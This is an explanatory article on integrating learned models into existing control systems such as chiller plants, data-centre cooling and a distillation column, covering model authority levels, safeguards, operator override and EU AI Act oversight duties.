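# Adding learned models to existing control and monitoring systems: human intervention, operator training and fault reporting

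## How existing control and monitoring systems work, and where a model can be added

Power grids, chemical plants, large buildings and hospital wards rely on automatic controllers, alarms and trained staff. Engineers add learned models to these systems to save energy, catch failing equipment sooner or advise the people in charge. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data, rather than from rules that people wrote, as in conventional control software. Owners usually keep the existing rule-based or feedback controller and place the model above or beside it. An operator, such as a control-room engineer, a facility manager or a nurse, watches the process and may intervene. How a model can help depends on the existing system, and a building's chilled-water plant illustrates most of the parts of such a system.

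### The plant and its feedback loops

A chilled-water plant cools one or more large buildings by circulating cold water. Fans blow warm indoor air across coils carrying the water, which absorbs heat from the air and returns to the plant. There, a chiller (a refrigeration machine built around a compressor) moves the heat into a second loop of water, and outdoor cooling towers release it to the atmosphere, mainly by evaporation. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) explains that larger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly so that one machine can take over from another.

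Sensors measure temperatures, pressures and flows. Actuators, such as valves, motors and switches, change something physical. A controller compares the sensor's reading with a setpoint, which is the target value for that reading, such as 10 °C for the water going out to the building. It then sends a command to the actuator. The sensor, controller, actuator and process together make a control loop.

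The usual controller in such a loop is the proportional-integral-derivative controller, or PID. Its formula has three terms:

u = Kp · e + KI · Σ(e · Δt) + Kd · (e − e_previous) / Δt

Here e is the error, the difference between the measured value and the setpoint, and Δt is the time between calculations. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error added up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The three K values are gains, which engineers adjust until the loop responds quickly without swinging back and forth. With the first term alone, the temperature can settle at a constant distance from the setpoint. The second term removes that offset, because even a small steady error keeps adding up. The third term amplifies sensor noise, and most heating and cooling loops leave it out.

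Pertzborn and Veronica (2021) give real gains for a laboratory cooling plant in *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory*, which makes a worked step possible. One loop there moves a valve that mixes cold liquid from the chillers with warmer liquid coming back from the building. Kp is 1.5, KI is 0.008, Kd is zero, and the calculation repeats every 10 seconds. The software first divides the error by 19.4 °C, the width of the allowed setpoint range. Suppose the setpoint is 10 °C, the sensor suddenly reads 12 °C, and no earlier error has built up:

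- The scaled error is 2 / 19.4, or about 0.103.
- The proportional term is 1.5 × 0.103, or 0.155.
- The integral term after one step is 0.008 × 0.103 × 10, or 0.008.

The sum, 0.163, moves the valve from its resting position of 0.5 to 0.663 on a scale of 0 to 1. The signal to the valve rises from 4.75 to 6.3 volts, and more cold liquid enters the loop. If the reading is still 12 °C after a minute, the integral term has grown to about 0.05 and the signal to 6.7 volts. The software stops adding up the error when the valve is near the end of its travel. Otherwise the accumulated error would keep growing when the valve could move no further, and the valve would stay at its limit after conditions had changed.

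In a factory, this calculation often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads inputs, applies stored logic, timing and PID instructions, and drives outputs. Building automation systems use similar small controllers. According to Pertzborn and Veronica, a chiller's refrigeration process is regulated by the vendor's own controller, which typically accepts only an on/off command from the building system. A model added from outside can use only the commands that the existing equipment accepts.

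### Choosing the setpoints

Supervisory control chooses setpoints and switches equipment on or off, while fast loops below it hold each setpoint. In most chiller plants it consists of written rules called the sequence of operations. In the laboratory plant, the first chiller starts once the cooling load has exceeded 3 kW for more than 100 seconds. The second takes over above 25 kW, and the plant returns to the first only when the load falls below 23 kW, so that it does not switch back and forth when the load hovers around 25 kW. Each changeover takes four and a half minutes. The second chiller runs at 17% of capacity for its first three minutes, so stopping the first one immediately would let the water warm by several degrees.

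Another rule adjusts the chilled-water setpoint. When the cooling-coil valves have been mostly closed for about three minutes, the building needs less cooling, so the software raises the setpoint by 0.28 °C and the chiller uses less power. When either valve is well open, the software lowers the setpoint again.

In a building's cooling system, one change affects many control loops. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, traces what happens when a room warms up. An air damper opens, the pressure in the duct drops and the fan speeds up. The coil valve opens further, more water or warmer water returns to the chiller, the chiller's load rises, and the cooling-tower fans speed up to release the extra heat. At some load, another chiller has to start. Changing a setpoint, by hand or with a model, sets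 off a similar chain of adjustments.

Rules for choosing setpoints are hard to write because the best combination depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the machines. Luo and colleagues point out that there are too many combinations for anyone to write rules that come close to the optimum in every case. Established rules can also contain faults. ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021) added standard control sequences for chilled-water plants to the guideline. ASHRAE (2024) later issued a correction because a sudden rise in load could leave the setpoint for the condenser water, the loop that runs to the towers, stuck for hours, although it did not expect this to happen in practice.

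### Screens, records and the safety system

Operators see all this through a screen called the human-machine interface. It shows equipment status and trends, raises an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range, and lets staff change setpoints or take manual control. Overrides, in which an operator rejects, changes or switches off what the automation does, are an old problem. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Chilled water plant optimization strategies can be deployed through traditional programmed sequence* recommends a dedicated graphic for the setpoint-adjusting rule, which uses no machine learning. The graphic shows the position of every chilled-water valve and is meant to help operators understand the rule and override it less often.

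A data archive, or historian, stores the readings and is the main source of training data for a learned model. Luo and colleagues got about 10,000 examples from a month of readings at five-minute intervals. But such an archive mostly covers settings that the old rules chose, so it holds little evidence about other settings.

Safety functions form a separate layer. NIST, the US standards institute, describes the safety instrumented systems common in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear facilities in its 2023 guide to operational technology (computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment). Such a system has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. It is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a control failure does not disable it. Some modern designs let the two systems communicate,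 or combine them in one device.

A chiller has a simpler arrangement inside its own controller. *Standard Protections*, part of a manual from the manufacturer Trane, describes an input that prevents the chiller from running when water stops flowing. It also describes a limit that acts before the low-temperature cutout, to keep the chiller from tripping. The limit is a control function, while the cutout is there for protection. A bad setpoint from a model or a person may trigger the cutout and stop the chiller, but it should never be able to prevent the cutout from acting.

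### The same layers in a grid control room and a hospital ward

An electricity grid spreads these layers over hundreds of kilometres. Its supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system polls remote sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, shows the results to operators in a control centre and sends out new setpoints. Protective relays at the sites can act on local measurements without waiting for the centre. Power stations, like chemical plants, use a distributed control system, in which a supervisory computer sends setpoints to local controllers on the same site. According to NIST, losing the microwave link that serves a transmission SCADA system could take a large generating unit offline and start a cascade of blackouts.

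Hospital patient monitoring has no automatic control loop. It fits NIST's description of monitoring systems in which sensors are not directly connected to actuators, and a person reads the values and responds. Sensors track heart rate or blood oxygen, the monitor sounds an alarm when a reading goes outside set limits, and a nurse or doctor decides what to do. A model added here changes what staff see and when, but it has no setpoint to adjust, so any benefit depends on how staff respond.

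### Where models sit in the Purdue model

Engineers commonly describe these layers with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that a team under Theodore Williams at Purdue University published in 1992. A standards committee formalised it in 2000, according to Control Global's *Is the PERA model still pertinent?* (2022). Networked devices have made the divisions between its levels less clear, and some engineers now question whether it still applies, but ISA, the automation engineers' society, still considers it essential to system design. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries use it to sort AI applications in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The middle column below applies the levels to the chilled-water plant.

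| Level | In the chilled-water plant | Example AI uses from CISA and partners |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Temperature sensors, valves, pumps | Source of data for training models or spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PID loops, the chiller's own controller | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Chiller sequencing, setpoint rules, operator's screen | Early signs of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
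| 3: site-wide supervisory | Data archive, maintenance planning across a campus | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Energy accounts, contracts, company planning | Improving business workflows; analysing plant and office data together, including for security threats |

Predictive models mostly belong at levels 0 to 3. The agencies place large language models, the kind behind chatbots, at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and strongly advise against using them for safety decisions. In the agencies' examples for levels 2 and 3, models only raise alerts and make recommendations. A model that sends setpoints directly to the plant, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, has more authority than any of the supervisory examples in the guidance, so its level in the hierarchy is a weak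 indication of how much control it has over the process.

### Three kinds of learned model

The simplest kind of learned model is one trained for supervised prediction. Engineers give a training program many past cases with known inputs and outcomes, and the program fits a model that estimates the outcome for new inputs. In a chilled-water plant, the inputs might be the weather, the hour and recent demand, and the outcome might be tomorrow's cooling load. The prediction affects the plant only when a person or another program uses it.

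Anomaly detection uses a model of how readings, such as pump speed and water flow, vary together in normal operation. It flags combinations that depart from this pattern. This suits rare faults, for which few past examples exist. But a flag means only that the readings are unusual, and the cause could be a failing pump or a new tenant with a room full of computers.

Reinforcement learning produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions in each situation, by scoring the consequences of actions over time. Luo and colleagues defined the score as the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in each five-minute step, so a higher score meant less energy. At each step their software:

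1. generated 100,000 possible combinations of setpoints and on/off commands within fixed limits;
2. used an ensemble of neural networks, trained on past operation, to predict the energy use and 24 other measured quantities for each combination;
3. discarded combinations likely to break a constraint, meaning a limit that the plant must respect, with an extra margin where the networks disagreed;
4. usually chose the combination with the best energy prediction, and occasionally a less certain one in order to learn from it.

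The reinforcement learning therefore uses supervised prediction. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) combines the two more visibly, for a four-chiller plant serving nine buildings at an Australian university. One model forecasts cooling demand 24 hours ahead. A second plans water flows over that period but carries out only the first step before planning again.

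The trials by Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the model and the existing rules. The model cut energy use by about 9% at a university plant and 13% at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. These results are good evidence that a learned model can beat competent rules at the supervisory layer, though they come from two sites. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

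Learning by trial and error is risky on real equipment, so engineers often train controllers that learn this way in simulation. The simulator must accurately predict the effects of bad decisions as well as good ones. Guo and Barooah (2025), in *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers*, cut the condenser water flow in a widely used chiller simulation to a tenth of its normal value. The simulation predicted return water at 90 °C, which no real chiller would produce, because it placed no upper limit on how much heat the condenser could pass to the water. A controller trained on such errors would learn the wrong consequences of its actions in the conditions where mistakes do the most harm.

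All three kinds can also be affected by drift, a change in the process, sensors or inputs after training that makes a model less accurate.

### Why owners add to a system instead of replacing it

Replacing a control system is slow and expensive. According to NIST, operational technology lasts 10 to 15 years or more, compared with three to five for office computing. Many processes run continuously, so owners have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. Changes need thorough testing and sometimes revalidation. Support may come from a single vendor, who can withdraw it if the owner installs third-party software without approval. NIST notes that extending an existing system is far more common than designing a new one.

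The existing control system also does things that a learned model does not reliably do. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID loops are still the main way to hold process variables at their setpoints, and that many research projects use reinforcement learning to tune or extend them. It adds that standard reinforcement learning has no built-in guarantee that a loop will be stable or settle exactly at its setpoint. Staff also know how the existing system behaves on a hot afternoon or after a power cut, and that knowledge stays useful as long as the system is kept. In the trials by Luo and colleagues, engineers modified the building's automation so that it could switch between its own rules and the model's commands. The automation's safety checks could still change a command before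 it reached the equipment.

Keeping the old system also has drawbacks. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats, and a model hosted in a remote data centre may respond too slowly for a fast loop, though a supervisory decision made every few minutes can tolerate more delay. Added controllers can also interfere with existing ones, and the existing loops may need retuning. In the laboratory plant of Pertzborn and Veronica, two supervisory rules, one for water temperature and one for pump pressure, both respond to the positions of the same valves, so the software lets only one act at a time. A learned model that changes either setpoint would be subject to the same restriction, and somebody would have to decide which rule takes priority.

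CISA and its partners warn that adding a model to a control system inevitably creates new failure states. The model can raise false alarms that distract operators or cause needless shutdowns, it may not meet the safety certification that an industry requires, and its network connections give attackers new ways in. Staff have to add these cases to their safety and incident procedures, including how to bypass the model and return control to the old system (fallback). The agencies also advise owners to check first whether an established technology would meet the need. In a chilled-water plant, that could mean retuning the loops and adopting the published control sequences before paying for a model.

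## Deciding how much the model is allowed to do

An owner who adds a learned model has to decide what it may do without a person's approval. At one extreme, engineers use the model to find better settings for the old controller and then disconnect the model. At the other, the model moves valves and starts motors itself. The table shows five levels of authority in the chilled-water plant.

| Degree of authority | What the model does | Who or what then acts on the plant |
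|---|---|---|
| 1. Tuning the old controller | Finds better gains or switching thresholds, usually in simulation | The existing controller, with settings that engineers have approved |
| 2. Watching and raising alarms | Flags a pump whose power use and water flow no longer match | Staff, if they agree that something is wrong |
| 3. Advising | Recommends a chilled-water setpoint of 8 °C | The operator, who enters the value or rejects it |
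| 4. Writing setpoints | Sends the 8 °C setpoint to the building's automation | The existing feedback loops |
| 5. Commanding equipment | Moves the mixing valve or starts a chiller | The model, within fixed limits |

Real installations can combine these. The software that Luo and colleagues tested sent both setpoints and on/off commands. Owners can also give the model little authority at first and more as evidence builds up.

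### Tuning the old controller

Offline tuning adds no new software to the running plant. Engineers review a short list of numbers before anyone uses them, and operators keep a controller they already understand.

Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this approach on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated process with the delays and conflicting goals of a real plant. The controller had to bring an output from 50 to 70 while limiting energy use and mechanical wear. It could adjust a main drive, a responsiveness setting and a calibration setting. A basic PID loop links one measurement to one command, so it could manage only the drive. The score was the negative of a weighted cost:

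score = −(1.0 × (error / 10)² + 0.005 × energy use + 0.005 × wear)

A score closer to zero is better. With the other two settings left at neutral, a tuned PID controller scored −291.56 over a test run. The engineers then trained a reinforcement learning algorithm from scratch 50 times. The best result scored −204.92, but other attempts failed badly, and one drove the output to 100 instead of 70. The engineers then fixed the two settings at the values the successful policy had found and retuned the PID controller by trying 100 pairs of gains. It scored −203.46, matching the best learned policy without the unreliability of reinforcement learning. But both settings were at the ends of their permitted ranges, so a simple search might have found them without reinforcement learning.

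*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) applied a related idea to a simulated reactor that makes a polymer in batches. Plants often run such reactors from a recipe, a sequence of phases with feed rates, target temperatures and conditions for starting the next phase, while PID loops hold the targets. The recipe in this study had three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, including controller gains. A learned model chose the numbers for each phase based on the reactor's state.

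Over 50 simulated batches, the learned recipes finished more than an hour faster on average than a hand-tuned recipe, and none broke a constraint. Models trained to control the feed and cooling directly did much worse. Of 288 such models, only 58 completed all 50 batches within the five-hour limit, and the one with the fewest violations still broke constraints in 1.54% of the recorded states. Keeping the recipe gave the model far fewer ways to go wrong. However, the model had to stay connected between phases, so this method gives it slightly more authority than purely offline tuning.

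Both studies used only simulations. On a real plant, the simulator's accuracy would limit how well the new settings work, and fixed settings cannot adapt to changes in weather or equipment wear. Operators may also be slow to suspect the new settings, because a badly tuned loop looks like the familiar controller performing poorly for an ordinary reason.

### Watching and raising alarms

A monitoring model only needs to read data. CISA and its partner agencies recommend sending that data out of the control network without giving the model a permanent connection back in, so that an attacker who takes over the model cannot use it to reach the plant. The owner gets earlier warning of faults, and a wrong output has no effect until someone acts on it.

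The agencies give a fictional example of a model meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its owner wants 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and requires that false alarms be rare and that alerts include enough context to act on. If the predictions are wrong, staff may replace working equipment too early.

When faults are rare, even a model with a low error rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model checks 1,000 machines a month, of which five are about to fail. It catches four of the five and wrongly flags 2% of the healthy ones. Staff receive about 24 alarms, and 20 of them are false. The agencies advise owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, because a 2% error rate sounds low even when most alarms are false.

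The model can also miss a fault, and operators who rely on it may stop looking for faults it has not flagged. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation, or the absence of one, despite other available evidence. Operators with a monitoring model keep all their existing duties and also investigate its alarms, so an owner who cuts routine inspections when the model is installed gives it more authority than the design suggests.

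### Advising

In advisory mode, the model recommends an action and the operator decides whether to carry it out. The operator may know things that the sensors do not measure, for example that a contractor is working on one of the pumps. Engineers can also examine each rejected recommendation before they allow the model to act by itself.

Reviewing recommendations takes the operator's time. A supervisory model that updates every five minutes produces 288 recommendations a day. Nobody can examine that many closely alongside other work, and an operator who accepts them all unread is no longer checking anything. Recommendations can also go out of date, since a setpoint calculated for the noon load may be wrong by the time somebody enters it.

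Advice therefore works best when decisions are infrequent, such as whether to take a chiller out of service next week. For frequent adjustments, it is more useful as a trial stage.

### Writing setpoints: Google's data centres

Cooling a data centre's servers takes a lot of energy. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a model that recommended ways to run the cooling more efficiently, while operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators learned from the recommendations, for example to spread the cooling load across more machines. But they also found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and they asked whether similar savings were possible without the manual work.

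By August 2018 the model was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly, under the operators' supervision. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collected readings from thousands of sensors. Like the software that Luo and colleagues tested, it used neural networks to find the combination of actions with the lowest predicted energy use within the safety constraints. It sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them and carried them out.

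Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards:

- The model estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence.
- Each chosen action passes two checks, one against constraints that the operators defined and another by the local control system against its own limits.
- The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in constant communication.
- The system continuously monitors for violations of the safety constraints.
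- If the model violates a constraint, control passes automatically to a neutral state.
- The transfer is smooth, to avoid sudden changes in the cooling.
- The site's ordinary rules remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the model at any time, and their commands take priority.

Only the first of these depends on the model's self-assessment being correct. The rest come from conventional software, the site's own controls or people. That matters because a model can produce wrong outputs with high confidence in conditions that its training data did not cover.

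The reported improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, as the training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million. The company measured the electricity used per unit of cooling, so the figure does not mean the data centres used 30% less electricity overall. It had also restricted the model to a narrower operating range than it might have, giving up some savings for safety.

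These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear, because Google compared the model with the plants' past performance, and other changes over the period could have contributed. The daily alternation in the trials by Luo and colleagues made them a fairer test, and the savings were much smaller. Gamble and Gao also don't report how often the safeguards acted or operators took over. Their account does give good evidence that sound advice can fail because the people who must carry it out have too much else to do.

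Once a model writes setpoints, the operator's job changes from approving actions to supervising a process, and the operator has to notice when a plausible setpoint is wrong. The feedback loops will hold whatever setpoint they receive, even a poor one. If a faulty sensor reads too low, the model may keep the water too warm for hours without any single command looking strange.

### Commanding equipment: the ENEOS Materials distillation column

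ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant purifies butadiene, one of the raw materials, in a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling point. Operators had to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to do this. The company had not been able to automate the task with PID loops or with the plant's advanced process control, which coordinates several loops.

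The company chose this column for that reason. It did not want to replace controllers that already worked well. In August 2020 it began a project with Yokogawa, the Japanese automation company, which had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The project then went through four stages:

1. The team built a simulator from plant data and trained the model on it.
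2. Engineers examined the model's behaviour. If they could not explain an action, or its energy benefit was unclear, they returned to training.
3. For six months, operators reviewed the model's recommended valve settings and typed the ones they accepted into the control system.
4. The model then set the valves itself, within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and its interlocks, which block unsafe actions, stayed active, and operators could switch the model off.

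The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the model, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had already reviewed the model's advice for six months, but evidently this had not prepared them for everything it would do.

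The trial then continued for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the model used 40% less steam than manual control, counting the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the model in March 2023. According to Control Global, a manager from the plant said at a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that it had operated for more than four years without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several coordinated models control the removal of acid gases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) gives initial reductions of 10–15% in steam and in amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

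Four years of routine production is a strong result for a model that commands valves. But all the accounts come from the two companies or from coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, and they are not fully consistent. The 2023 announcement says the same model stayed in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later company account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. The two may refer to different shutdowns, but this case is not reliable evidence that an owner can avoid retraining.

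The column also has an awkward fallback. When Google's model is stopped, the site's ordinary rules take over. Plant staff at Yokkaichi explain that they can also stop their model and return to normal operation if something goes wrong, but normal operation there means adjusting the two valves by hand, because conventional automation had never controlled them successfully. Operators who have not done this for years may be out of practice when they need to. The staff in Yokogawa's account rate the model's reliability at 100%, and people that confident in a model have little reason to keep practising.

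### How much direct control to allow

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and delays in the model's response. A person in the loop takes part in the decision before the model's output affects the process. The agencies worry mainly that when a model acts directly, a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also argue that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for emergencies.

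Experience at Google and ENEOS Materials supports giving the model more direct control. In both places, operators found the manual work a burden and wanted to be rid of it. The Yokkaichi staff also say that the model can work both valves at once, which a person cannot do. Requiring approval for every movement would have brought back much of the work the model was meant to remove, and it is uncertain how well people oversee frequent automated decisions.

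The agencies recommend limiting direct control but do not rule it out, so the disagreement is smaller than it first appears. For a model that changes control logic by itself, they suggest using thresholds or independent sensor readings to bring in a person at particular points. Google's arrangement is similar. Operators set the boundaries in advance and can intervene at any time, but do not approve each action.

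An owner can usefully compare how quickly a wrong action could cause harm with how quickly something other than the model could stop it. A large building warms slowly, and its chillers have their own protective cutouts, so a model can reasonably write setpoints there after a trial period. A wrong switching command on a transmission grid can take effect almost at once, and an operator watching the screen may be unable to stop it. Advisory mode is the better choice in that case unless separate equipment can block the command. The published successes do not establish whether direct control is safe for such systems, because they come from processes with working safety layers and plenty of time to train and test.

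### Language-model assistants in control rooms

Grid and nuclear control rooms hold large collections of procedures, alarm records and shift notes, which makes them an obvious place for an assistant based on a large language model. The assistant could find the right procedure, summarise a burst of alarms or draft a handover note without being connected to the controls.

Such an assistant can still influence the plant through the operator. CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions because the models can produce plausible but false information. Developers usually build some randomness into these models, so the same question may produce different answers. An attacker may also be able to hide instructions in text that the model reads, which is called prompt injection.

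Conventional software can compare a setpoint with a limit, but an invented step in a summary of an emergency procedure is much harder to check automatically, and it may read as well as the real steps around it. An assistant that opens the approved procedure at the relevant page is therefore safer than one that paraphrases it. If operators under time pressure act on the paraphrase without opening the original, the model is in effect making the decision, even though its official role is only to help with documents.

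Owners may acquire AI features they did not ask for, such as models that predict how a grid's frequency will change, because vendors increasingly build AI into control equipment. The agencies advise owners to get details of these features in the contract and to keep the ability to disable them.

### What the choice means under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act by postponing those duties and changing the definition of a safety component. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

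A learned model in a control or monitoring system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, which includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The second is through product law, which applies if the model is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent assessment before sale. A model that protects a power grid would normally fall under Annex III, while one that monitors patients may fall under the rules for medical devices.

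Under the amended definition, a safety component is a part intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The legal test therefore depends on the model's purpose and the consequences of failure, and only indirectly on how much authority the model has. A model that only warns of dangerous pressure in a gas network is probably a safety component, while one that writes setpoints to save energy in an office building probably is not. Data-centre cooling is less clear, since a failure could destroy equipment without hurting anyone. The definition mentions property, but the provision that brings optimisation software back into scope mentions only health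 and safety.

Moving a model to advisory mode may help take it out of the high-risk class but will not necessarily do so. The Act exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task or prepare material for an assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text from another law firm, shows that a provider relying on this exemption must document its reasoning and register the system. When the European Commission decides whether to add uses to Annex III, it must also consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it.

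#### Oversight and staff competence

The amendment left Articles 14 and 26, the main provisions on human oversight, unchanged. Article 14 concerns design, which is the responsibility of the provider, the organisation that develops the system or has it developed under its own name. People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate to the system, the provider must enable them to:

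- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. An owner that develops a model for its own plant can be both provider and deployer, and then has both sets of duties.

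For industrial systems, neither article requires a person to approve every action. A model may write setpoints or command equipment if competent people can follow what it does and stop it safely. A company would not satisfy Article 26 if it gave an operator a stop button but no authority to press it during production.

Article 4 imposes a separate duty that applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. Since the amendment, providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This weaker duty does not replace the competence requirement in Article 26.

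#### Dates and existing systems

The high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered through product law. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026. The legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards were late and there were delays in setting up national authorities.

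The amendment took machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain for two years. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a person and leaves no record that would let the driver find out why. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but they argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

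Systems already in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. It does not mention retraining, so owners who have to retrain a model because of drift may be unsure whether they remain exempt. An owner relying on the exemption should record what each update changes, and get legal advice before giving an existing model more authority.

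## Connecting the model so that the old controller can take over

A model that writes setpoints or commands equipment must be connected so that the existing controller can check each command, reject it and take back control. Engineers have to decide what triggers a takeover, how to avoid a sudden change during it, and who may return control to the model. BCOOLER, chiller-plant software developed at DeepMind, Google and Trane, is a useful first example because Luo and colleagues, who tested it, describe its working cycle in detail.

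### One five-minute cycle of BCOOLER

BCOOLER repeats the same calculation every five minutes and has to finish within one minute, while the readings are still fresh:

1. The software reads 50 measurements, such as temperatures, flow rates and whether each machine is running. The engineers picked these from 176 available signals.
2. Hand-written rules decide how many chillers should run. A chiller may switch on and off only once every two hours, but the neural networks predict just 15 minutes ahead, so the engineers did not leave this decision to them.
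3. The software generates candidate actions. Each candidate is a complete set of values for 12 commands, for example chilled-water temperatures between 40 and 52°F (4 to 11 °C) and one to three cooling towers. The software drops candidates that break an action constraint, which is a limit on the commands themselves, and keeps at most 100,000.
4. Ten neural networks predict what each candidate would do over the next 15 minutes. The software drops those likely to break an observation constraint, which is a limit on a measured result such as the water temperature.
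5. In 95% of cycles the software picks the remaining candidate with the best energy prediction, after a penalty where the networks' predictions differ. In the other 5% it picks at random among promising candidates and favours the uncertain ones.
6. The building's automation system checks the chosen action again before passing it to the equipment.

Without the action constraints, even four possible values for each adjustable quantity would give about 10 million combinations. The software therefore applies the constraints while building each candidate, so it does not complete combinations that it would have to discard.

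At 5% of 288 daily cycles, about 14 actions a day are exploratory. These have to pass the same checks as the others, but an operator who sees one may wonder why the plant has left its usual pattern, so it helps to label them on the operator's screen.

### Checking predictions against a limit

A candidate passes an observation constraint with an upper limit u if

mean prediction + α × standard deviation ≤ u

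The mean and standard deviation are taken over the ten networks' predictions, and a larger α makes the test more cautious. BCOOLER used an α of 1. Suppose the chilled water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C) and the mean prediction for a candidate is 44.2°F. If the standard deviation is 0.5°F, the sum is 44.7°F and the candidate passes. If it is 1.0°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the candidate fails. With an α of 2, the candidate would fail even with the smaller deviation.

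For an upper limit, the networks predict the sensor's highest reading during the 15 minutes, so a short peak counts as a violation. For a lower limit, they predict the lowest reading.

The ten networks have the same design, but each starts from different random numbers and receives the training data in a different order. Their predictions tend to be close together in familiar conditions and to spread out in unfamiliar ones. However, all ten learn from the same readings, so the margin protects against gaps in the data much better than against faults in it. If a sensor always read one degree too low, all ten would reproduce the error, and the standard deviation would stay small.

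The software can enforce an action constraint with certainty, because it only has to compare each command with a limit before sending it. An observation constraint depends on a forecast, which the weather or a sudden rise in demand can make wrong, so Luo and colleagues accepted small violations of these constraints. An owner who needs a firm limit should express it as a limit on the command wherever possible. For other limits, the owner should rely on equipment that measures the actual result, such as the chiller's own cutouts.

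### Why the constraints were hard to write down

BCOOLER had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. Facility managers could easily tell whether something was wrong in a particular situation, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance in a form that software could check. They had also never needed to put numbers on much of what they knew about the plant.

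Some limits also changed with conditions. One constraint capped a water temperature at a value that depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the manager. Some sensors also caused trouble by reporting in different units from those used in the constraints.

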